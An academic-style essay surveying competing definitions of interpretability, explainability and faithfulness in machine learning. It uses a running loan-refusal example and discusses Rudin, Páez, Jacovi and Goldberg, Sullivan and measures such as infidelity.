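Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability relative to an audience, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" (quoted in Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019, *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*). By this definition, the credit formula is interpretable to a banker but perhaps not to an applicant who is uncomfortable with algebra. The tree is interpretable to her if the lender shows her only her own 20 answers. The network is interpretable whenever some method can produce an understandable account of it.

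The definition is unclear about what the account has to get right. "Too little in savings" is understandable, but it misdescribes the formula. A defender could reply that a false account does not explain anything, and Doshi-Velez and Kim probably had this in mind. The words "or to present" weaken that reply, because they make presenting an alternative to explaining.

Their more distinctive argument is that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. It can be incomplete because nobody can list every input and its proper output in advance, or because a requirement such as fairness is hard to quantify. Lipton similarly argues that people ask for interpretability when the quantity that training optimises differs from what matters in use.

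His example is a model described by Caruana and colleagues, which predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat would have given them less care, because the model predicted deaths under existing treatment rather than who needed treatment. A doctor who could see the role of asthma in the model would probably spot the danger, but someone without medical knowledge might not. An explanation therefore makes up for an incompletely specified problem only if its reader knows what is missing.

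The argument gives no reason to want an explanation when nothing important is missing. Silva and colleagues suggest that most voice recognition users do not want an explanation as long as the software works.

Murdoch and colleagues (2019) are concerned with knowledge. Their definition, which Beisbart and Räz (2022) quote in *Philosophy of science at sea*, requires the "extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model", and the knowledge may concern relationships in the data as well as those the model has learned. Sokol and Flach summarise their three criteria:

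- **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model predicts.
- **Descriptive accuracy** is how faithfully the explanation describes the model.
- **Relevance** is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into the problem it has chosen.

The credit formula has perfect descriptive accuracy because it is its own description. If it predicts repayment badly, though, the lender will learn little about borrowers by studying it. The large tree also has perfect descriptive accuracy, but a list of its million questions is relevant to almost nobody. The network may predict best, but it is difficult to describe accurately in a form somebody can use.

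Murdoch and colleagues' definition covers work that others would exclude. Breiman learned which variables mattered for survival with hepatitis by scrambling a random forest's inputs, without having to follow the forest's votes. What he learned counts as relevant knowledge under that definition, but it would not satisfy Gilpin and colleagues, who, as Beisbart and Räz note, require people to be able to understand a system's operations.

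### Understanding the cause of a decision

According to Miller, Biran and Cotton (2017) define interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This definition depends on what counts as a cause. Miller recommends an account by Halpern and Pearl, which he summarises informally in three conditions. The cause and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred if the cause had taken some other value, and the cause contains nothing irrelevant.

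For the refused applicant, "two late payments" and "one year in the job" each meet all three conditions, since changing either one could have got her the credit. Her debt does not meet them, and neither does "two late payments and debts of four tenths", because the debt adds nothing to the late payments. A clerk can apply the same test to the tree by changing some of her answers, and to the network by rerunning it. So all three models are fairly interpretable for this decision, even though nobody could read the whole tree or the whole network.

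Sokol and Flach object that researchers use "cause" too freely and should keep it for conclusions from causal models. The objection is fair for claims about borrowers, since the lender's formula cannot show that late payments cause defaults. It is weaker for claims about the formula's output, because the lender can change one input, hold the others fixed and see how the output changes.

Later papers also report the definition differently. Beisbart and Räz quote Biran and Cotton as requiring that people can understand a system's "operations", through introspection or an explanation. Silva and colleagues report that the pair reserve "interpretability" for a model's internal workings. On that version the network is not interpretable, because a lender may know that the late payments made the difference without knowing how the network used them. Sokol and Flach give the wording about causes as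 a definition of *explainability*. Two authors who cite "Biran and Cotton's definition" may therefore disagree about whether the same network is interpretable.

Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing but separates both from explanation. He regards explanation as one way for an observer to gain understanding; another is to build a system whose decisions are easier to understand. He also denies that showing a chain of causes is enough to explain a decision. Giving the applicant all ten million multiplications would be what he calls causal attribution, and somebody would still have to select the part that answers her question.

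The definition excludes justification because justification concerns why a decision is good. Sokol and Flach report an earlier definition of justification from Biran and McKeown, in which it conveys "why we should believe that the prediction is correct". The two accounts are not quite equivalent. A lender might correctly predict that an applicant will miss payments and still be wrong to refuse her if the law required it to lend.

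### Three conventions for two words

Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. The philosophers Beisbart and Räz also think it most natural to equate the two, and would define both in terms of understanding. The understanding they have in mind includes answers to several kinds of question about a model, not just why it produced a particular output.

Under a second convention, a model is interpretable if it is designed so that people can understand it, and explainable if a separate method can account for its outputs afterwards. Rudin uses the words roughly this way. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* calls interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, and gives sparse linear models and shallow decision trees as examples because they need no extra tools. The trees have to be shallow because one as large as the lender's, despite having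 the right kind of design, is far too big for anyone to understand without help.

Physicists have a third convention. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses interpretability for the structure of a model and explainability for its scientific content. A model is interpretable if people can understand or approximate how it gets from inputs to outputs. It is explainable if they can also connect what they find to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same.

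One of their examples is the density of a dark matter halo, the huge cloud of unseen matter around a galaxy. A common formula is

density = k / [(r/a) × (1 + r/a)²]

where r is the distance from the centre, and k and a are numbers that researchers fit to simulations. The formula is easy to read. Well inside the distance a, doubling r roughly halves the density, and far outside it, doubling r divides the density by about eight. Yet Gambhir and colleagues write that physicists cannot explain why halos have this specific shape. The three conventions therefore classify it differently.

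| Model | The words are synonyms | By design or post hoc | Structure or domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo formula | Interpretable, so also explainable | Interpretable, with no need for a post-hoc method | Interpretable but not explainable |
| Credit formula | Interpretable, so also explainable | Interpretable | Interpretable, and explainable in part |
| Network with a post-hoc method such as LIME | Both, as far as people understand it | Explainable but not interpretable | Explainable only as far as someone has interpreted it |

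The physicists' distinction fits the two people who disagreed about whether the credit formula is interpretable. She was judging the formula's structure, while he wanted to know why each late payment adds three points, which is a question about lending. Lenders know why late payments should raise the score, but nothing they know seems to require that it rise by three points in particular.

It also directly conflicts with the second convention. Gambhir and colleagues write that explainable but not interpretable models generally do not exist, because someone has to identify a part or behaviour of the model before connecting it to anything known. Under the second convention, a neural network with a post-hoc method attached is normally explainable but not interpretable. Zhong finds the same reversal in the wider literature, where some authors hold that interpretable models can explain their outputs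 by default and others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default.

The physicists' claim is less bold than it looks, since they accept partial interpretation. Their example is a prediction in particle physics that requires nearly impossible integrals, though physicists can still recognise and explain how the result scales. If noticing a single pattern in the outputs counts as partial interpretation, then every explanation will come with some interpretation. Sullivan, whose view Beisbart and Räz report, argues that scientists can learn about melanoma from an opaque network if they have good evidence of how the network relates to the disease. In her view, uncertainty about that link limits their understanding more than ignorance of the network's workings does.

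Gambhir and colleagues also have trouble with their own categories. They list AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable, but add in a footnote that biologists' knowledge of how proteins mutate helps explain its predictions. They also count access and documentation as parts of interpretability, so the lender could make its formula uninterpretable just by keeping it secret.

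### Justifying a refusal and justifying the model

"Justification" is also ambiguous about what is being justified. Miller's definition refers to justifying a decision, whereas Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word for justifying the use of a model at all, for everyone it might be used to judge.

A lender can have a justification for its method without having one for a particular decision, and vice versa. Suppose it tests the formula on 1,000 old loans that it kept out of the training data, and the formula gets 900 of them right. That may be a good reason to use the formula, but it does not justify refusing an applicant whose two late payments were a clerk's error. A lender that decided by tossing a coin would have no justification for its method, but it would sometimes make a good decision by refusing a person who could not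 possibly repay.

Some faults are visible only across many decisions. Suppose the 1,000 borrowers belong to two groups of 500, and the formula makes 20 mistakes in one group and 80 in the other. It is still right about 900 borrowers, and the reasons in any single refusal letter might look sensible.

Huang and Grote divide the justification of a model into epistemic and moral parts. The epistemic part is about reliability, which developers usually establish from the model's track record, without needing to look inside it. A good record can mislead if conditions change or the model relied on an accidental pattern in the data, and some researchers use explanations to look for such failures. The moral part includes fairness, legitimacy and whether the model predicts the right thing. For example, a health system that wants to find the sickest patients but trains its model to predict healthcare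 costs may overlook sick people on whom little money has been spent.

They separate all this from two things an individual may want, recourse and contestability. Recourse means learning how to get a better decision next time. A loan applicant might learn, for example, to stay in her job until she has been there four years. Contestability means having enough information to demand that the lender revoke its decision. To contest a refusal, the applicant has to find the mistake herself, whereas the model's developers and the lender have to show that the model is reliable.

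Huang and Grote acknowledge an opposing view from Dishaw (2025), who holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. Ordinary usage supports this view, since a refused applicant who asks "how do you justify this?" is unlikely to be satisfied with "the formula is right nine times out of ten". But the figure is a proper answer to a regulator who asks why the lender uses the formula. In expert systems, a justification could also apply to a rule, which is broader than a single diagnosis but narrower than the whole program. The reasons Clancey found missing from MYCIN were of this kind.

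### Krishnan's case against the demand

It may be a mistake to ask for interpretability at all if people want so many different things from it. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that the term and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is a correct formal definition of it.

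Defining "interpretable" as "understandable" does not help much, because it leaves open what people should understand. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists the candidates as the prediction, the inner workings that produced it and the reasons that justify it. Krishnan argues that these are different things. The path by which an input activates parts of a network does not translate neatly into reasons for the output, just as a person who describes her neurons firing has not given her reasons for an answer.

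Krishnan also argues that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other means. A lender worried about discrimination can count the mistakes in each group, as in the example of 20 and 80, without interpreting the model. She objects that talk of a "black box problem" treats one possible solution as the problem, which discourages people from looking for other solutions.

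Beisbart and Räz think she moves too quickly. They reply that interpretability may be valuable in itself, but this reply is weak because they admit elsewhere that the usual argument for such value is insufficient. They also argue, much more convincingly, that interpretability might be useful for so many purposes that it is worth pursuing in general, as money is.

The argument from incomplete problems strengthens that reply. Krishnan's advice works when people can state their aims and test for them directly. Testing the pneumonia model for accuracy, or for equal error rates between men and women, would not have revealed the problem with asthma. The testers would have had to think of asthma first, whereas a doctor looking through a readable model could have come across it. The argument does not justify every demand for interpretability, because a lender that already knows what it is worried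 about should probably run the direct test, which takes less work and gives a clearer answer.

Krishnan's conclusion is milder than her title. Pedeferri quotes her as saying that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

### Interpretation as a second explanation

In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher reply that having other solutions is no reason to stop defining the term, particularly when people confuse it with related terms. They propose separating explainability from understandability, which leads them to conclude that neural networks are already explainable.

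They argue that four established philosophical accounts of explanation all apply to networks. In the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from facts and at least one general law. One could explain the refusal this way by deducing the output from the applicant's details and the network's fixed rules of calculation. In another account, the facts only have to make the event probable, so it might be enough that the network refuses 95% of applicants with records like hers. A third account requires tracing the causal processes behind the event, and the fourth requires describing the parts and activities that regularly produce it.

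None of these accounts limits the length of an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred smaller laws that together imply that law. Erasmus and colleagues infer that added complexity can make an explanation worse or harder to understand, but cannot stop it from being an explanation. Deducing the decision takes one line for the formula, 20 for the tree and millions for the network, but on this view all three decisions are equally explainable. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability would then be one between accuracy and understanding.

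Interpretation then means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may cover all or part of the original, apply to the model everywhere or only near some inputs, and preserve the original's structure or only approximate it. The small weighted formula that LIME fits around one application is presumably a local and approximate interpretation of the network's full calculation. This usage nearly reverses the second convention, because every network is now explainable and post-hoc methods make it interpretable.

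Beisbart and Räz find the distinction rather arbitrary. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be strange if every model were already explainable. They also say that researchers usually have a model they do not understand, rather than an explanation they want to simplify.

Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the parameters and the input together already provide the explanation, even if it is unwelcome. But this answer is open to an objection they raise against some philosophers, who hold that explanations are physical parts of the world and exist whether or not anyone describes them. On that view, every network has an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reject this argument for their conclusion because it makes explainability irrelevant to what people ask of machine learning, and they say they are concerned with explanations scientists actually give. A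 scientist is unlikely to give a deduction with ten million steps, and the applicant who received it would still have to ask why the lender refused her.

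## Arguments over whether an explanation must be faithful

Any explanation the refused applicant can follow must leave out most of the network's calculation. Researchers disagree about whether it may also be inaccurate, as long as it helps her understand the network or gives her a good reason to accept the decision.

### Faithfulness without human approval

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human approval in any test of faithfulness. A judge who sees a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, along with an explanation, will take the explanation as a report of how the model reached the prediction. But how convincing he finds it depends largely on what he already believes about reoffending, so his approval is no evidence that the report is accurate. They also reject comparisons with answers that people have marked as correct, because a model's mistakes need explaining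 too, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may well look wrong.

They even distrust improvements in people's performance as evidence that an explanation is faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer gets 80 right, while one who reverses the answers with highlighted punctuation gets all 100 right. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model chose its answers.

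The highlights are useful to this user as a warning, and may help her more than an accurate account of the model would. Jacovi and Goldberg do not deny this usefulness, but she would still be wrong to conclude that the model had relied on commas.

Their claim that people cannot judge faithfulness is more doubtful. They reason that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is true of the lender's network, but researchers can test an explanation method on a model they already understand, such as the credit formula. The method may still do worse on models that nobody understands.

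Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model on some inputs. Researchers had been refuting one method after another by finding such inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A lender could abuse this standard, because an applicant who is told that "our explanations are 92% faithful" learns very little about the explanation in her own letter. Measuring faithfulness for single decisions would answer that objection, but Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact definition of such a measure to future work.

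### Rudin's argument from imperfect copies

Rudin thinks that a partly faithful explanation is not good enough when someone's liberty or health is at stake. If an explanation calculated exactly what the black box calculates, she argues, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong about the black box for some inputs, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Since nobody can be certain which explanations are wrong, she argues, nobody can trust them or the black box. She concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand.

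The first step works only for explanations that are themselves copies of the model. The statement "Clearing your debts would not have changed our decision" describes one applicant's case and doesn't copy the model, so it can't be wrong about other applicants. The lender can confirm it by rerunning the network. Rudin objects that explanations of this sort leave out too much. She shows two maps of the regions a network attended to in a picture of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such a map might be perfectly accurate and still fail to explain why the network chose either label.

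A simplified copy of a model can be wrong in some cases without being untrustworthy in the case at hand. For example, a short list of rules might agree with a lender's network on 900 of 1,000 applications.

| Applicants | Number | Rules agree with network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Employees have much more reason to trust the rules than the overall figure suggests, and self-employed applicants have much less. The lender can get better evidence by running both the rules and the network on the application in question. If the outputs differ, the explanation is wrong and the lender should not send it.

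Even if the savings rule from the first example refuses the same applicant as the network, it may do so for a different reason. To find out, the lender would also have to change the applicant's savings, or whatever the network uses to estimate them, and see whether the network's output changes. So Rudin is right that a high rate of agreement is poor evidence about reasons, but she is too quick to infer that nobody can check an individual explanation.

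The last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, is the weakest. If the network has predicted repayment well for years, a bad explanation gives no further reason to trust it, but does not cancel that record.

Rudin's comparison between models is harder to answer. She asks why a court should accept an approximate account of a black box if it could have a readable model that predicts equally well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

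Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries it is about 3%.

Rudin notes, however, that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against paying for a secret model, but weaker evidence that readable models can match deep networks. She claims only that accuracy often differs little when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or debt. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there too.

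Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this more strictly, requiring deployers to prove that no such model exists. That would be very hard to prove, since failing to find an interpretable model does not show that there isn't one. Rudin's milder alternative, which would make companies report the accuracy of interpretable methods alongside that of their own models, seems easier to enforce.

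Her advice may be impossible to follow for large language models, since nobody can replace one with a decision tree. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares her distrust of post-hoc methods and adds that someone who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to read the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities, to do the reasoning. A person refused a benefit could then dispute a particular link in the diagram. Leonelli admits that the step from text to variables remains unsolved. If the language model misreads someone's income at that step, the error would still need explaining.

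### Understanding as the goal

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees with Rudin that explanations of black boxes cannot be wholly true, but this troubles him much less. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Páez argues that nobody can meet this requirement for a deep network's decisions, because nobody can trace them through the network's internal values. But explanations are meant to help people understand, and people often understand things through representations that are partly false. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed relies on a strictly false theory, yet it would be odd to say that she cannot understand the collapse. Páez therefore wants simplified models that are, in a phrase he takes from the philosopher Elgin, "true enough" for their users.

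One of his examples is a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make the network easier to follow. It must still include the right lines, stations and intersections, so it is accurate about everything a passenger uses it for, but it could badly mislead someone deciding whether to walk to the next station. The example gives a good reason to choose what an explanation should be faithful about, but it doesn't justify giving up faithfulness.

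Other false beliefs do not help us understand at all. The philosopher Pritchard describes a man who thinks vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies that this intuition is reliable only in simple cases, where someone can give a complete account of the causes. Yet "too little in savings" is surely more like the belief about vandals than like Newton's physics, since savings played no part in the formula's decision.

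*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) supports a similar approach, arguing that a correct explanation may not be a good one because the listener may be unable to follow it. For example, nobody could follow an explanation that consisted of ten million multiplications. But this does not show that a good explanation may be incorrect.

In practice, Páez wants a simplified model to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. He also doubts that people can understand a decision just by changing inputs and watching the output, since this gives them only weak generalisations. They need some grasp of the model as a whole, which a LIME chart for one applicant does not provide. It is also hard to know when someone has understood a model. Speith and colleagues (2024) describe the lack of clarity about what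 it means to understand an AI system as a roadblock for the field.

### Idealisations in science and in explanations

Fleisher (2022) took the comparison with science further. According to Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), he argued that methods such as LIME work by idealisation, the deliberate use of false assumptions. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. LIME treats a network as if it were a small weighted sum, to pick out the few inputs that made the difference to a decision. If the gas law can explain despite its false assumption, LIME may be able to as well.

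Sullivan accepts that falsehood in itself is not the problem, but she replies that somebody still has to show that the particular falsehood is harmless. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the interactions between particles. At low pressure and high temperature, physicists can put these interactions back into their equations and get almost the same result, so the law distorts only what makes no real difference. At high pressure the interactions do make a difference, and physicists use another law.

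She contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Distance mattered to the question people were using the model to answer, so the assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. RIVM later removed the assumption.

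Sullivan considers several tests for telling the two kinds of case apart. One requires the explanation's simplified model to give the same output as the original for every input, which would make it Rudin's perfect copy. Another, which she calls elimination, can be applied to a single decision. It runs the original model without the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same.

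Elimination has to cover combinations of inputs. Suppose the lender's network refuses applicants if either their rent or their account fees suggest low savings, and one applicant's rent and fees both do. Replacing only one of them with a harmless value changes nothing, because the other still triggers a refusal. Each looks irrelevant by itself, but the network grants the loan when the lender replaces both. With 20 supposedly irrelevant inputs there are more than a million combinations, so a complete test would take a lot of computation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* raises another problem that would affect this test. An applicant must have some salary, so the lender has to replace hers with a different one, and the result may depend on which one the lender chooses.

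Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations, but she knew of no experiment that had tested elimination. Part of her evidence is that researchers have deliberately designed models so that both methods miss the most important input. The methods might work better on an ordinary lending network. Her argument is therefore a reason to test each use of LIME, but it doesn't show that Fleisher's comparison is mistaken in principle.

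Physicists know where the gas law breaks down, but an applicant who receives a chart of weights probably doesn't know that the chart holds only for applications like hers, or how similar they have to be.

### Leaving causes out and making them up

*Explaining Explanations in AI*, by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, also compares simplified models to scientific ones, but draws a more cautious conclusion than Páez. They call such a model a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. An expert who knows where the model is reliable can use it to answer many questions, but it may mislead a layperson.

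An example adapted from Miller shows why a list of weights is so easy to misread. Suppose someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If he is told that it has three wings, he will assume that it lost one. If he is told that it has two, he may decide it is a fly. He will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single number for the importance of wings describes his reasoning, because the effect of a wing depends on how many other wings there are and on the legs.

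For people affected by decisions, Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer contrastive explanations of the form "if your application had looked like this, you would have got the loan". A program can find one by searching for the application c that is closest to the real application x and gets the desired result:

minimise distance(c, x), subject to model(c) = grant

This can be exact because the program runs the model itself instead of approximating it. With the lender's formula, a change of one late payment, one tenth of income in debt or one year in the job can count as one step. The applicant has two late payments, debts of four tenths of her income and one year in her job, and she needs to bring her score from 8 down to 3. Two successful applications are two steps away. One has no late payments, and the other has one late payment and two years in the job. But she cannot undo a late payment,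 and if the lender rules out that change, the closest successful applications are three steps away. One has four years in the job, and the other has three years in the job and debts of three tenths.

All four statements are true of the formula, and which one she hears depends on how the lender defines distance. Faithfulness alone does not prevent a malicious explainer from choosing explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision, a risk that Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about.

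Miller's finding that people expect only one or two causes supports shorter explanations, but not a looser standard of faithfulness. An explanation that gives two causes out of ten omits eight true ones, but it doesn't need to include any that had no effect. It can be entirely true, although its reader may still draw false conclusions from it.

### Matching the story that readers infer

Jacovi and Goldberg took up this problem in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) and concluded that faithfulness was not enough. They looked at models like that of Lei and colleagues, in which one part selects words from the input and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the prediction uses nothing else.

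The selecting part, however, processes the whole text and may already have determined the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the reviewer was disappointed that it was too short. The selecting part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on only the word "disappointed", which leads the predicting part to output "negative". A reader would think the model had simply misinterpreted "disappointed", when the real cause was its bias against "Iran".

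The two parts could also pass information through a code, such as the positions of the selected words, and Lei's training objective does not rule this out. To test for such a code, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the pattern of selected positions, without any of the words. For Lei's method, the classifier predicted the model's output with 59.7% accuracy on one set of texts with two possible labels, against 50% by chance, and with 41.4% accuracy on news articles with four labels, against 25%. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the model used the pattern, since complaints, for example, might tend to come at the end of a review.

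Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read intentions into an explanation. A reader may take highlighted words as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence it gathered afterwards. They call an explanation aligned if the story the reader infers matches what happened. They see pursuing plausibility, or trying to make explanations more convincing, as an ethical problem because a system designed to persuade has a different goal from a user who wants to understand.

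They propose reversing the order of the steps. The model first predicts from the full text. A second part of the system then selects some words, and the model must give the same answer when it sees only those words. The highlights can then accurately be described as evidence for a decision already made, and the system can guarantee that they support it.

Even with this guarantee, the model could classify the film review as negative because of "Iran", and the second part could then select "disappointed" and pass the check. Readers would no longer be wrong about the order of events, but they still would not learn what caused the decision. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that attending to what readers infer can make an explanation more plausible without making it faithful. Designers would also have to find out what readers infer,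 which may differ between groups.

### When a justification is enough

Some people who ask for an explanation want to know whether the output is right. Zerilli (2022) writes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. If that is the aim, and if reasons can show that an output is right however the model found it, the reasons need not describe the model. Wick and Thompson defended their separate line of explanation on similar grounds.

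The argument that an explanation need not be faithful is strongest when the reader can check the reasons completely. Suppose a language model states that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, and it doesn't matter whether the model found them by trying divisors or remembered them from its training data. The same is true of a longer proof if a person or a proof-checking program can verify every step. A cited source works similarly if it is reliable and supports the claim.

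Most decisions about people do not allow a check of this kind. A proof remains valid whatever it leaves out, but reasons for refusing a loan can become weaker when another fact emerges. "She has paid late twice" is a good reason for caution until one learns that she was in hospital both times and has since paid everything back. The person choosing the reasons can easily omit those facts, so a list of sound reasons may fall well short of showing that the refusal was right.

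Even a perfect justification is inadequate for some purposes. Knowing the factors of 8,051 does not help a user tell whether the model will correctly factor 9,991 into 97 × 103. To predict the next output, the user needs to know something about the model's method, or at least its record on similar problems.

Plausible explanations can also conceal bias, since each refusal letter may look sensible even when the model makes far more mistakes in one group than in another. Counting the mistakes in each group is enough to detect the bias, but identifying the input that produced it requires an accurate account of the model.

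Blame also depends on what happened. If the applicant never paid late, a clerk may have typed the wrong number. If her record was right, the network may have relied on her postcode, and its developers would be responsible. The same justification would fit both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg list assigning blame and justifying a decision as separate purposes of human explanation, and a lender that is asked who is to blame does not answer by justifying its decision.

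### Explaining in order to find faults

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, think researchers have focused too much on reassuring users. They divide the field into two cultures. BLUE explanations serve customers and patients, who want to know whether a decision was fair and can be trusted. RED explanations serve developers and scientists, who want to find a model's faults or learn something from it. Biecek and Samek argue that RED explanations have been neglected and need more methods.

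They give Rudin the same answer. They read her as criticising explanations that make a questionable model look acceptable to the public, and reply that developers should use explanations to question every model, especially in high-stakes decisions. This includes models that others call transparent, because they think even ten parameters can make a model difficult to analyse.

Biecek and Samek reject the idea that there is one true explanation for a method to find. Researchers often test explanations of a model's predictions on medical images by comparing them with a doctor's outline of the tumour. A mismatch may mean that the explanation is bad, or that the model is relying on the wrong part of the image, which a developer needs to know. They recommend combining several explanations that show different aspects of a model.

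They still list faithfulness to the model and data among the aims of RED explanations, but for BLUE explanations they list simplicity and ease of understanding instead. This may be a fair description of current research, but it would be a poor standard. The refused applicant is a BLUE reader, and she needs an accurate reason at least as much as the developer does in order to spot the clerk's error or decide what to change. Their reply also doesn't address Rudin's main comparison, because a developer would presumably find faults more easily in a readable model if an equally accurate one were available.

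### A faithful account of a model and a claim about the world

Scientists often explain a model because they want to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that faithfulness is not enough for this. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, but neither checks whether the model works the way the world does. Even a highly reliable model and a highly faithful explanation of it therefore do not justify a claim about how the world works.

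Their first case is a set of networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Maps of the important regions showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. Researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped to tell the sources apart. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful, but readers needed to know about radiology and where the images came from to see that the markers were not a sign of disease.

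In the second case, the misleading clue is present everywhere. If sick patients always lay differently from healthy ones, a network that detected posture would predict as well in every hospital as one that detected disease. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two networks. Someone would have to create an exception, for instance by adding signs of disease to an image while keeping the posture the same.

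The third case has no misleading clues. A tiler lays one tile on the first day, then adds borders of three, five and seven tiles on the next three days, so the totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16. One model adds up the odd numbers and another squares the day number, and both always predict the total correctly. A faithful explanation of the second model is that it squares the day number, which is true of the model but doesn't describe how the floor grew.

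Oh and Jin accept that if scientists restrict the model in advance so that it has to share the structure of the phenomenon, its explanation might describe the world correctly, but they point out that the scientists would have supplied that structure themselves. They also accept that a reliable model can justify believing its predictions, and that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses when other evidence supports them.

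Their argument does not weaken the applicant's claim to a faithful answer. She asked why the lender's network refused her, and "your late payments tipped the decision" can be a true answer even if late payments do not cause anyone to default. The lender would need other evidence to tell her that late payments cause default.

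## Measures of faithfulness and why they disagree

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness but left the formula to later work. Without one, researchers tend to show a few examples that look right. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three relied on such examples alone. Many numerical measures exist, but two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

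### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for feature attributions. A researcher changes the input, uses the attributions to predict how far the model's score will fall, and compares the prediction with what happens:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here s(x) is the model's score for the input x, φ is the list of attributions, and I is the change subtracted from the input. The product φ · I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. The researcher chooses which changes to average over, and a lower average is better. Under this measure, an attribution is therefore a prediction of how much the score will change.

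For the lender's formula, the weights (3, 1, −2) have an infidelity of zero whatever changes are made to the inputs. For example, the weights predict that removing the applicant's two late payments will lower her score by 3 × 2 = 6, and the score does fall from 8 to 2.

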